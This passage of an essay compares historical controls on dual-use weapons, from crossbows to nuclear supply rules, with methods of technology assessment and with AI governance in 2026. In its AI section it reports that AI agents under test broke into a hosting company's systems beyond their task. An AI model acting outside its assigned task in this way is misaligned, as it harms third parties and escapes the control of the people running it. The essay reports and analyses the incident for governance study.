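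By then, Pakistan had another route to the bomb. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked for a Dutch contractor to a European uranium-enrichment company. He went home in 1975 with designs for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and he knew which firms made their parts. Pakistan bought many of these parts separately, often before the suppliers' governments had thought to control their export. Khan and his associates later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through companies in Dubai and elsewhere, and had parts made in a Malaysian factory. In October 2003, American and British intelligence had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to Italy. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on television two months later.

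A thief can copy a centrifuge drawing as easily as a hacking tool, but someone who has the drawing still has to build the machine. Libya had centrifuge designs, thousands of parts and plans for a bomb, but after years of trying it had no working enrichment plant.

Controls can still cause delays even when smugglers sometimes evade them. Suppose a plant needs ten restricted parts and a smuggler has an 80 per cent chance of getting each one (invented figures). If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. With a second attempt at each missing part, the chance per part rises to 96 per cent and the chance of a complete set to 66 per cent. A determined government will probably get every part eventually, but it may change its mind before then. Argentina and Brazil both built enrichment plants outside international inspection, but gave up any military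 ambitions around 1990, after civilians had replaced their military rulers.

### Did the nuclear controls work?

On a pessimistic reading, restrictions on nuclear exports failed against the countries that most wanted a bomb. Pakistan and North Korea both got one after supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and India went on to build an arsenal. North Korea made its first plutonium in a reactor based on a published British design. The group also relaxed its own rules in 2008, when it exempted India from the requirement that buyers open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, largely because the United States wanted a closer partnership with India.

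The optimistic case is that only nine countries have the bomb in 2026, although dozens could probably have built one, and that the number has not grown since North Korea's first test in 2006. The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 member governments. Like Kennedy's warning, the controls could have made a difference only in countries that wanted a bomb, and among those only in the ones that needed foreign help to build it. Libya is the clearest example, although it was also under sanctions and wanted better relations with the West.

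Supplier controls cannot stop a country from enriching uranium once it has learned to make its own equipment, as Iran shows. Iran started with Khan's designs and eventually built thousands of centrifuges. Israeli and American air strikes badly damaged its enrichment plants in June 2025. Inspectors had estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade, and in early 2026 they still could not verify what had happened to it.

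### Telling civilian from military

Almost all military technology has some civilian use, yet governments can agree to limit some dual-use weapons and not others. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the difference depends on two properties of the technology.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian activity. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions of a technology look different, whether countries develop them differently, where they deploy them, and how quickly they could convert one into the other. If the two are hard to tell apart, a country can cheat without hiding the activity, and its rivals will want inspections.

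*Integration* is how widely armies and businesses use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more secrets an inspection can reveal. For example, an inspector at a factory that makes drones for many purposes may learn about weapons and products that the agreement does not cover.

| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Agreement is easiest (long-range missiles since 1970) | Inspection is necessary but tolerable (nuclear technology) |
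| **Many uses** | Countries watch from outside or limit inspections (warships, aircraft) | Agreement is very unlikely (cyber weapons, drones since 2006) |

Nuclear technology is dangerous, and its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. But it is also separate from other military technology, so a visit to a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. When West German officials discussed inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, they worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but not wider military secrets. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

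The United States and the Soviet Union held talks on banning anti-satellite weapons but did not agree on a ban. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the United States regarded as civilian. Inspections might have settled such arguments, but they would have revealed details of satellites that had become important to both armed forces and businesses. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that these disclosures could create "an unacceptable risk".

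Vaynman and Volpe's best evidence comes from long-range rockets, because the technology changed while the rivals stayed the same. In 1964 the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for spacecraft and missiles. The United States would not agree to freeze missile numbers unless it could inspect both, the Soviet Union refused inspections, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in underground silos while larger space rockets took off from well-known sites. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Better spy satellites and a more equal balance of nuclear forces may also have helped, but American intelligence reports from the period describe the rockets themselves as easier to tell apart.

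The theory looks less convincing across all 29 episodes that Vaynman and Volpe examined, which cover 24 technologies. They count 23 episodes as strong support, one as moderate support, five as neutral and none as evidence against. But where they predict only "modest prospects", both success and failure can count as support. For example, they count both the failed missile freeze of 1964 and the successful Non-Proliferation Treaty as strong support for the same hypothesis. They also count the lack of any agreement on motor vehicles as strong support, though it is not obvious that any government wanted one.

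More importantly, governments can sign an agreement and then break it. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, and then ran an enormous secret germ-weapons programme. Vaynman and Volpe treat the missing inspections as a sign of the problem they describe, but they mainly measure what governments could agree on, not whether they complied.

### What the four cases support

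| | Who could supply it | What it took to make | Could others see cheating? | What users gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Crossbow, 1139** | Workshops in many towns | A bowyer and a smith | Yes | A very effective weapon |
| **Modern rifles, 1890** | Factories, mostly in countries that signed | Precision machinery | Seldom, once guns had left port | A means of resisting conquest |
| **Gas, 1915** | Each power's own industry | Ordinary chemicals | Yes, after an attack | A possible way to break the stalemate |
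| **Nuclear technology, since 1974** | A few industrial countries, then Khan's network too | Years of work by a state | Often, with inspectors | A bomb that many did not want |

Restrictions worked better where a few suppliers could agree and buyers could not easily make the weapon themselves. The suppliers also had their own reasons to cooperate. In 1890 they wanted to rule Africa, and after 1974 even the Soviet Union and the United States wanted to limit the number of countries with nuclear weapons. Where one supplier gained from selling while another bore the danger, as at Jibuti, weapons still got through. Being able to see violations was not enough to make a ban work, since the bans on crossbows and gas failed even though neither weapon could be hidden in use.

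Four cases cannot show how much each condition matters. If each of the four conditions is either favourable or unfavourable, there are 16 combinations, and four cases can cover at most four. The favourable conditions also tend to occur together, because a weapon that is hard to make usually has few suppliers. The measures had different aims as well. The Church and the Hague conference tried to stop people from using a weapon, while the Brussels Act and the Nuclear Suppliers Group were meant to stop people from getting one.

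Comparing gas in 1915 with gas today avoids some of these problems. Chemicals have become more widely available since then, yet most governments have destroyed their chemical weapons, so a ban can work even when the weapon isn't hard to make. Differences since 1915 include inspections and the masks, protective suits and more effective weapons that modern armies have. These armies give up much less by doing without gas than the armies at Ypres would have.

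## What methods exist for anticipating consequences, and how well do they work?

Most restrictions on crossbows, rifles and nuclear equipment came after people had seen what the technology could do. In the 1960s, American politicians began looking for a way to learn about effects sooner. Pollution, nuclear power and the war in Vietnam had made the public warier of technology, and Congress got much of its technical advice from the government departments whose projects it had to judge. Congress turned to technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's likely effects to inform decisions about it.

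### The Office of Technology Assessment

On 13 October 1972 a new law set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to advise Congress. A major study usually took a year or two and went roughly like this:

1. A congressional committee asked for a study. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, decided whether to approve it.
2. A few staff members defined the question and recruited an advisory panel, which usually included scientists, businesses and groups that the technology might harm.
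3. The staff read the research, commissioned papers from outside experts and held workshops.
4. They sent drafts to the panel and other reviewers.
5. They published a report on the options open to Congress and the likely results of each, without recommending one.

In an August 1982 report on electronic mail and the US Postal Service, one of roughly 750 it produced, OTA thought that two-thirds or more of the mail could travel electronically, and that the number of items the Postal Service delivered would probably peak within ten years. The number kept rising until 2006, when it reached 213 billion, nearly twice the 1982 figure, and has since fallen by almost half. First-class mail, which includes most letters and bills, peaked in 2001 and has fallen by more than half.

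The analysts therefore had the wrong date, although they were right about the direction. They missed the date partly because computers also made it cheaper to compile mailing lists and print advertisements, so companies posted more of them. The forecast fails under the rule that Fye and colleagues used, which allows an error of only three years in a ten-year forecast. But Congress had more than two decades' notice of a serious threat to one of the country's largest employers.

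Another 1982 study, not by OTA, made the opposite kind of mistake. It examined teletext and videotex, which many people expected to bring electronic information to the public through televisions or special terminals. The researchers predicted that by 1998 these services would be fairly widespread, and that people would use them to send messages, find information, shop and monitor things remotely. The Pew Research Center thought this was not a bad description of what happened, although it happened on the internet, whose ancestor had fewer than 300 host computers in 1982. Forecasters usually predict devices better than uses. These researchers may have predicted uses well because people already wrote letters, shopped and looked things up, and would obviously want to do so more easily.

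### Who does this work now?

Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in 1994 and promised to cut spending, starting with Congress's own budget. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost about $22 million a year. Its critics said it was slow and duplicated the work of other bodies, and some resented its sceptical reports on President Reagan's plan for missile defence. It closed in September 1995. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it again.

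As of 2026, the audit office GAO does much of the technology assessment for Congress. It began this work in 2002 and created a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. Several European parliaments, including those of Britain, France and Germany, have their own offices or pay an outside institute. Denmark's board of technology became known for conferences at which a panel of ordinary citizens questioned experts and wrote the conclusions. It later lost its state funding and became an independent foundation.

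*Eclectic, random, intuitive?* (2017), an article about how technology assessors use history, describes a change in their role. Classic assessors gave information to legislators and otherwise stood aside. Practitioners of newer methods, such as the constructive technology assessment developed in the Netherlands, try to influence a technology while engineers are still designing it. They bring together developers and outsiders, such as regulators and funders, who tend to think differently. Developers imagine the technology succeeding and work out the steps to get there, so they play down obstacles and harms. Outsiders compare it with other ways of doing the same job.

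### Pool and the telephone

Retrospective technology assessment is the study of what people predicted about an old technology and what they could have predicted. Coates and Finn did this for the Atlantic cable. In 1983 the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool published a study of the telephone.

Pool collected 186 predictions from the 65 years beginning with Bell's 1876 telephone patent. Book and Frontani later applied his method to the internet in *Forecasting the Internet* (2002), which also explains how he classified predictions. The examples here are invented.

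| Type | Form of the prediction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | People will use it in a certain way | Farmers will telephone to ask about prices |
| B | They will use it in a certain way, and this will change society | Farmers will telephone to ask about prices, so merchants will find it harder to cheat them |
| C | Wide use will change society | The telephone will make country life less lonely |
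| D | Anything else | The telephone will need better wires |

Separating the types helps because a type B prediction can be half right. Farmers may telephone as expected and still get cheated.

Pool then used hindsight to separate the good forecasts from the bad. Few of the forecasters had analysed the market. The best forecasts came from people who considered both what was technically possible and what customers would pay for. Alexander Graham Bell, for example, understood the equipment, and in March 1878 he wrote to the organisers of a new telephone company in London, who needed to find subscribers. Most telephones were then on private lines between two fixed points. Bell described wires running from houses, shops and factories to a central office, where staff could connect any two of them, with lines between cities to follow.

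Forecasts that the telephone would defeat crime were wrong. Most came from journalists and reformers, not from the police or the people building the network. The forecasters imagined householders calling for help, but criminals such as bookmakers and bootleggers could use telephones too.

This does not mean that experts are generally reliable. Book and Frontani mention a study in which high-school seniors were as good as industry experts and academics at predicting whether a technology would succeed. Bell's success is also consistent with the idea that developers play down problems, because he was predicting how people would use the telephone. Developers have good reason to study how their inventions will be used, but much less reason to study possible harms.

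### Tarr and the sewers

Joel Tarr, a historian at Carnegie Mellon University, edited a 1977 collection of retrospective assessments. In *Historians of Technology in the Real World*, Hirsh (2011) credits him with making a strong case that history can inform policy. Tarr's work on American sewers, some of it with colleagues, is a good example of what retrospective assessment can offer.

In the nineteenth century, cities piped clean water into houses, and households began using far more of it. Most cities had no plans for removing the water, so it overflowed the cesspools. They then built sewers, most of which emptied into rivers that supplied drinking water to towns downstream. Many of those towns suffered outbreaks of typhoid until they began to filter and chlorinate their water. People could have foreseen the overflow without predicting the future of cities, because water that enters a house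 has to leave it.

Forecasters can also use history to correct careless projections. Hirsh objected to energy companies that justified large new power stations by assuming that American electricity demand would keep growing as it once had. Demand had grown by more than 7 per cent a year in the 1960s but by only about 0.7 per cent a year in the decade to 2009. His objection held for about another ten years, but in the 2020s demand began to grow faster again, partly because of new data centres.

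### The trouble with hindsight

Historians already know how old predictions turned out, and this affects which ones they think are worth collecting. In late 1876 William Orton, the president of Western Union, refused to buy Bell's telephone patents for $100,000. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* (2026) says this made him famous for the worst decision in American business history. But if 100 inventors had offered him patents at that price and only two would ever be worth it, refusing them all would have been right 98 times, and people would remember the two mistakes.

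Hindsight can also make a reasonable argument look silly. In 1879 William Preece, a senior engineer at the British Post Office, told a parliamentary committee that Britain had less need of the telephone than America because it had plenty of messenger boys. People still quote this as a joke. Yet Preece was considering the market, as Pool's best forecasters did, and the telephone did spread more slowly in Britain. (Cheap messengers were not the only reason. The Post Office also wanted to protect its telegraph business.)

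The choice of technology also matters. Rosenberg, Pool, and Book and Frontani all studied technologies that had become important. People who predicted great things for videotex may have reasoned just as well as Bell, but fewer historians look for them. Albright avoided this problem by starting from Kahn and Wiener's list.

Book and Frontani found 244 predictions about the internet from 1993 to 1995, mostly in newspapers and magazines. They searched for words such as "predict" and "forecast", so they probably missed people who described the future without using those words. They did not try to grade the predictions, because most were too vague to measure. For example, one prediction was that people would use software agents to assemble personal electronic newspapers. Some people later did, but the prediction did not specify how many people would have to do so for it to count as correct.

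Pool was careful about what a single forecast can show. Etheredge (1997), in *What Next?*, recalls his example of three possible outcomes with probabilities of 30, 30 and 40 per cent. Pool would predict the third, but he would also predict that he was wrong, since there was a 60 per cent chance that one of the others would happen. Judging such a forecaster fairly requires many forecasts with probabilities attached. About 40 per cent of the events he gives a 40 per cent chance should happen. Hardly anyone attached probabilities to forecasts about the telephone.

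Comparisons with the past can also mislead assessors. Andrews gives the example of drones, which planners compared with piloted aircraft. Even after civilian drones became common, many military strategists judged them by payload and speed, which made a cheap quadcopter look unimportant. *Eclectic, random, intuitive?* recommends consulting historians before relying on such comparisons, because a good comparison also shows how the present differs from the past. But the article's answer to whether historical research improves assessments is "We cannot tell, at least not yet."

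### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that better forecasting would not solve the basic problem, which is that people can easily change a technology while it is new but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and change has become "expensive, difficult and time-consuming".

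Collingridge's answer was to make decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that mistakes show up quickly, do little damage in the meantime and are cheap to reverse. Big nuclear power stations do badly by this standard because they take many years to build and cost a great deal before anyone learns whether they were a good idea. His approach differs from the strictest form of precaution, which requires a maker to show that a product is safe before selling it, because he expected people to make mistakes and wanted to keep those mistakes small.

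Suppose a government can buy 1,000 units of a new device for $10 million (all figures here are invented). It could instead buy 100 for $1.5 million, watch them for a year, and then buy the rest for $9.5 million. If the device has a hidden flaw, each unit will do $50,000 of damage in the first year, and the government will then scrap whatever it has bought.

| | Buy 1,000 now | Try 100 first |
|---|---|---|
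| No flaw | $10 million | $11 million |
| Flaw | $60 million | $6.5 million |

The trial costs an extra $1 million if the device is sound and saves $53.5 million if it isn't, so it is worth doing if the chance of a flaw is more than about 2 per cent.

But a trial helps only if the flaw appears in time. According to Andrews, the refrigerator makers who developed chlorofluorocarbons had patents by 1930, and scientists knew by 1934 that the ozone layer protects life from ultraviolet light. Nobody connected the chemicals to the ozone layer until 1974. A trial of a hundred refrigerators would not have revealed the problem. Because scientists had been measuring the atmosphere since 1957, they could confirm the new theory within a year. In 1987, governments agreed to phase out the most damaging of these chemicals, which had been in use for half a century. So an entrenched technology can still be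 changed, especially if a few companies make it and can sell something else instead.

Andrews also points out that designers usually test what their funders care about. Drug companies have to test for harm, first on animals and then on larger and larger groups of people. Social media companies have tended to run small trials that check only whether a product works, and then release it to everyone.

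### Does this work for weapons?

A country that delays a weapon may give its rival an advantage. In the invented example, suppose that delaying a flawless device by a year would let a rival do $50 million of harm. If the device has no flaw, the trial then costs $51 million more than buying at once. The trial is worth doing only if the chance of a flaw is above about 49 per cent. Fear of a rival can thus make a reckless choice look reasonable, so it matters whether the fear is justified.

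In 1968 the United States began testing missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, known as MIRVs. The main public justification was that they would overwhelm Soviet missile defences. Critics warned that the Soviet Union would copy them and that both sides' missiles would then be more vulnerable to a first strike. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both countries to suspend deployment of new strategic weapons, but the United States deployed the missiles that June. In 1972 the two countries agreed to limit missile defences severely, which removed much of the original reason for MIRVs, but deployment continued. The Soviet Union tested its own version in 1973 and put it on larger missiles that could carry more warheads. In 1974 Henry Kissinger, who had been President Nixon's national security adviser, said, "I wish I had thought through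 the implications of a MIRVed world."

A joint pause in testing would have suited Collingridge's rule well, because each side could have watched for the other's test flights and resumed its own if the other cheated. Once the tests were complete, nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a missile carried. The United States was about five years ahead, so a short delay would probably have done it little harm. But officials could not be sure of this. The Soviet Union was already testing a missile with three warheads, and some American officials wrongly believed that it could aim each one separately.

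Sales are harder to correct because the seller cannot recall the weapon, as the CIA found when it tried to buy back its Stingers. A supplier can still limit the harm from a mistake. It could send a few missiles at a time and require the empty launch tubes back before sending more, which would reveal hoarding while the stockpile was still small. It could also fit short-lived batteries that only it can replace. Neither method would help with a stolen hacking tool, and an ally who is losing a war may not accept these terms.

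### What nobody measures

Soon after Congress created OTA, White complained in *Technology Assessment from the Stance of a Medieval Historian* that assessors compared costs and benefits too narrowly, because they answered only the questions their military and business clients had asked. Opponents of a new dam might care more about kingfishers than electricity, and White asked, "How do you apply cost-benefit analysis to kingfishers?" He wanted assessors to study a society's values and habits as well as its prices.

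One of White's cases was the chimney, which let wealthy families heat private rooms. They stopped eating and sleeping in the hall with their servants, and in his view the classes grew apart as a result. An assessor who measured only fuel and warmth would have missed this social effect.

White did not explain how to weigh such things against money. This is a weakness because an assessor could appeal to vague values to justify almost any conclusion. A safer method would be to write down each unmeasured effect, who might know about it, and what evidence would show that it was happening.

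### Questions to ask about a new tool

- Who else would want this, and could they afford it? (Pool's best forecasters considered the technology and the market together.)
- If this makes one step cheaper, what will people need more of? (Andrews suggests looking at how strongly demand responds to price.)
- Where will the problem go once this has solved it here? (Tarr's history of sewers)
- Who might lose by it, and has anyone asked them? (OTA's advisory panels)
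- What else would do the same job? (the outsiders' question in *Eclectic, random, intuitive?*)
- If it does harm, how soon will anyone notice, and what will it cost to stop? (Collingridge)
- If a rival is the reason for hurrying, how far ahead is the rival really? (the multiple-warhead missiles)
- What matters here that nobody has measured? (White)

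## Do these precedents carry over to AI?

People writing about how to govern artificial intelligence (AI) often cite nuclear weapons as a precedent. They mostly mean large models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text and other data. By 2026 these models can write software, prove theorems and find security flaws. The same model can help a bank's staff write letters and help a criminal break into the bank, so weapons and trade tools are both plausible comparisons.

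### Forty-three works on the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for articles and reports in English, then checked their reference lists for more. To qualify, a work had to be mainly about AI, examine a nuclear case or theory in some depth, and make recommendations. She sorted the works by the problem they address.

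| Problem | Nuclear history they use | One lesson they draw |
|---|---|---|
| Early years of a new technology | Wartime secrecy and the first plans for international control | Important ideas leak even under strict security |
| Rivalry between states | Deterrence and the arms race | Rivals who can damage each other's AI facilities may hold back |
| International agreements | Inspections and arms treaties | Computer chips are easier to monitor than software |
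| Safety rules within a country | Regulation of nuclear power | Developers should show in advance that risks are below a set limit |

Hatz found that writers use the analogy in three ways. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence. Some look for mistakes to avoid, such as the 1946 American plan for international control of the bomb, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to preserve America's lead. Others use the radical proposals of the 1940s to show that serious people once considered such ideas, so that equally ambitious ideas for AI seem less outlandish.

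She also records many objections. A nuclear weapon is one kind of device, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is hard to detect and changes quickly. Private companies lead AI development, and governments do not agree about its dangers as they did about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. There has also been only one nuclear age, so nobody can see how it would have gone under different policies.

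Hatz replies that the analogy can be useful despite these differences, because learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. This is true, but by that standard the analogy would almost always count as useful, whether or not the policy would work for AI. Her method also cannot show that nuclear history is a better guide than the history of the telegraph, since people who found nuclear history unhelpful were less likely to write works that qualified for inclusion.

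Several works in the review propose controlling advanced chips as governments control uranium, because few companies can make the chips. But chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and a trained model can spread outside the controls altogether. What a model has learned is stored in its weights, a very long list of numbers that a thief can copy like any other file. In this respect a model is more like a hacking tool than like uranium. Nuclear supply controls gained time because a country with stolen centrifuge drawings still had to build the centrifuges, whereas someone with stolen weights needs only enough computers to run the model, far fewer than it took to train it.

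### Is AI more like electricity?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that people should stop thinking of AI as a separate species or a potential superintelligence, though they don't mean that its effects will be small. They offer this view as a description of present AI, a forecast and a recommendation.

The forecast depends on a distinction between three stages. Jotwell, a site where law professors review scholarship, illustrates them with legal research. Building a better language model is invention, using it to make a research tool for lawyers is innovation, and getting law firms everywhere to adopt the tool is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to be slow even when invention is fast. The slow arrival of electric power in factories supports their view.

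*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply, accepts that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. A slow start is little evidence of continuity. The cannon, for example, took decades to replace the trebuchet.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* defends its thesis, that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, partly by calling it "a very weak claim". Its weakness makes the thesis easier to accept but less useful to a forecaster, because such technologies have had very different effects at very different speeds.

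*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI to nuclear technology for the worst risks, to the Industrial Revolution for work, and to earlier computers for how AI spreads. This is sensible because each comparison answers a different question. The paper's argument that societies have always absorbed such shocks in the end is less convincing. One of its examples is the exchange of people, crops and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492, which killed most of the indigenous population of the Americas. Any list of disasters that humanity absorbed also excludes, by definition, the kind it could not absorb.

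In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) draws a gloomier comparison, rating AI harder to control by agreement than nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on most of eight criteria. The paper's game theory, supported by computer-checked proofs, shows when competitors will all do something that leaves them all worse off. The proofs cannot show that AI developers are in that position, and the eight ratings are Dasdan's own. Dasdan compares AI with arms control that succeeded. Adding failures, such as the ban on gas shells before 1915, would help to show whether the eight criteria distinguish success from failure.

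### Restricting who can use a model

Events in 2026 tested some of these comparisons. On 7 April, the American company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. Anthropic had used it to find thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system. The company gave selected organisations access so that they could fix their own products first. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco among them.

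This resembled the way nuclear suppliers sell only to customers they trust, except that the customers never received the model. It stayed on computers under Anthropic's control, and they sent it requests, which the company could monitor or refuse. The CIA had no such control over a Stinger once a guerrilla had it. A hosted model therefore meets Collingridge's standard fairly well, because the supplier can reverse a mistake quickly, as long as nobody has stolen the weights. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* points out that the restriction made theft more tempting, and left one lightly regulated company with the means to attack almost any well-known software. A stolen model would also be harder to neutralise than a stolen exploit, because fixing a flaw disables the exploit that uses it, while a model can look for another flaw.

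The restriction was brief. When Anthropic expanded the programme, it said that it lacked strong enough safeguards for a general release and that, as far as it knew, so did every other developer. On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. According to Fortune (2026), the safeguards block answers in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and in most cases a weaker model answers instead. An Anthropic executive told the magazine that the company had become more confident in these safeguards. That may be true, but the company also had customers waiting. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that by September both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. By then OpenAI was imposing a similar restriction, at first limiting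 the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers.

A few months' delay can still be useful. Suppose software makers know of 1,000 flaws and fix a tenth of those remaining each week (invented figures). After nine weeks, 387 would be left, and after 26 weeks, 65. But a fix protects only the people who install it, as the Coruna attacks on old iPhones showed.

Developers who release open-weight models largely determine how long such a delay can last. Anyone can download the weights of these models, so their makers cannot monitor users or cut them off. At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the strongest closed ones.

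Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (April 2026) forecast that abilities like those of Mythos would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely. Inventors have often been wrong about users, but this forecast was at least partly right, because within five months, according to Axios, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI restricted its model too. But if open-weight models stay only months behind, a supplier's restriction may last only months, whereas nuclear controls sometimes lasted decades.

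### Deciding what to publish

A developer can also use an unreleased model to find something dangerous. At first, Anthropic published such findings. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two improved attacks on encryption and digital signature methods. Neither affected any system in use.

The next findings did affect systems in use. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had, while testing unreleased models, found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, and urged everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. Three days earlier, the NSA and two other government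 offices had also seen no "immediate and widespread threat".

Neither the companies nor the government named the affected methods, since a full account would help attackers. But CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) describes how increasingly dire speculation filled the gap, including fears that banks would be exposed within days. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, worries that organisations will now rush to replace their encryption, at great cost, and break important systems in the process. A warning specific enough to help defenders can also help attackers. Soghoian describes how a well-known programmer studied which methods the NSA wanted people to abandon and inferred what the hidden discovery might be.

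*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises AI forecasts for treating society as passive, and the week's events also support that criticism. People respond to what they expect a technology to do, and their response can be disruptive before the technology has done anything. Investors sold bitcoin that week without knowing whether the discovery affected it.

The nearest precedent is probably the physicist Leo Szilard's campaign, before the atomic bomb existed, to persuade colleagues not to publish fission research. Katja Grace, whose work Hatz reviewed, judged that Szilard had limited or ambiguous success at best. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz also reviewed, concluded from Soviet spying on the bomb project that rival AI developers would stay close behind even if the leading developer had wartime security.

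The companies seem to accept that their secret will not last. They said in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones, and both now plan to finish replacing their own encryption in the first half of 2027. The secret therefore has to hold for months to protect even these two companies, which are among the best informed in the world, and other organisations will probably need longer. When the NSA's Windows exploit was in danger of leaking, Microsoft could write one fix for everybody's computers. Replacing a method of encryption, however, requires work from everyone who uses it, and it doesn't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

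The NSA also wants to control how companies look for such weaknesses. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story, cites two unnamed people who said the agency might require security clearances and a first look at important findings. They also said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused this research at the agency's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions. But in their joint statement, the two companies endorsed a leading cryptographer's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

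The American government tried to control encryption software in the 1990s and failed. Controls may be easier for now, because only a few companies have models that can do the work, but that advantage will shrink as open-weight models improve. The NSA also has mixed motives, because it both breaks and protects codes. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses, which nobody outside the agency can answer.

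### When the tool acts outside its task

In almost every earlier case, a person chose to use the weapon, even if the maker never meant that person to have it. An AI agent is a model connected to other software so that it can carry out a task in many steps, choosing each one itself. It can do things that neither its maker nor its user asked for.

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) calls the break-in inadvertent and one of several recent breaches involving advanced AI models. In August OpenAI reported that it could have reacted sooner.

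One could call this an ordinary accident, in which a hacking test got out of hand much as a careless army might let shells land outside a firing range. Older technologies have also done harm that nobody intended. Nitroglycerine blew up in transit, and NotPetya spread far beyond Ukraine.

But a shell follows the path it was fired on, and NotPetya repeated instructions its programmers had written. An AI agent can respond to an obstacle by trying something else, so an error in its task or surroundings can lead to a long series of competent actions. The closest precedents may be people rather than devices. The CIA relied on Pakistani intelligence, which had its own purposes, to hand out Stingers. The comparison is imperfect, because governments have much more experience bargaining with allies and punishing employees than supervising software.

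This matters for controls because most of the earlier ones were checks on buyers. The Brussels Act required licences, and nuclear suppliers ask for inspections. Such checks would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, since OpenAI was running the agents. Besides the device, its users and its effects, forecasters now also have to consider what the device may do without instructions. Testing is the obvious way to find out, but the break-in happened during a test.

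### Is AI following the usual pattern?

History is a better guide to AI if AI develops as earlier technologies did. Makrehchi proposes five tests of whether it still does.

| Test | Sign of the usual pattern | Sign of a break |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Simple trends still predict how well models perform | The trends fail abruptly in many fields |
| Self-improvement | People still oversee how models improve | Systems substantially improve their own training without oversight |
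| Control | Audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm | Harm grows faster than oversight |
| Resources | Computing power, energy and data limit progress | Those limits disappear |
| Adjustment | Jobs, schools and laws adapt within years | Change overwhelms them within months |

In 2025 Makrehchi saw strong signs of the usual pattern but would not rule out a break. The tests are useful because they define in advance what would count as evidence, but they could be falsely reassuring. A model could improve at mathematics exactly on trend, and its developer might still not expect it to find weaknesses in working cryptography. The adjustment test would have revealed little about the cotton gin, whose largest effects took decades to appear.

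A model's abilities are also much easier to measure than its effects. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan warns that tests of a model don't show whether products built on it are useful. Someone who correctly predicted a model's score would still have to predict who would use the model and how other people would respond.

The forecasters Wise studied predicted the social effects of new devices less accurately than the devices themselves. Nothing about AI makes its effects look easier to predict, so there is little reason to trust precise forecasts of what it will do to jobs, crime or politics.
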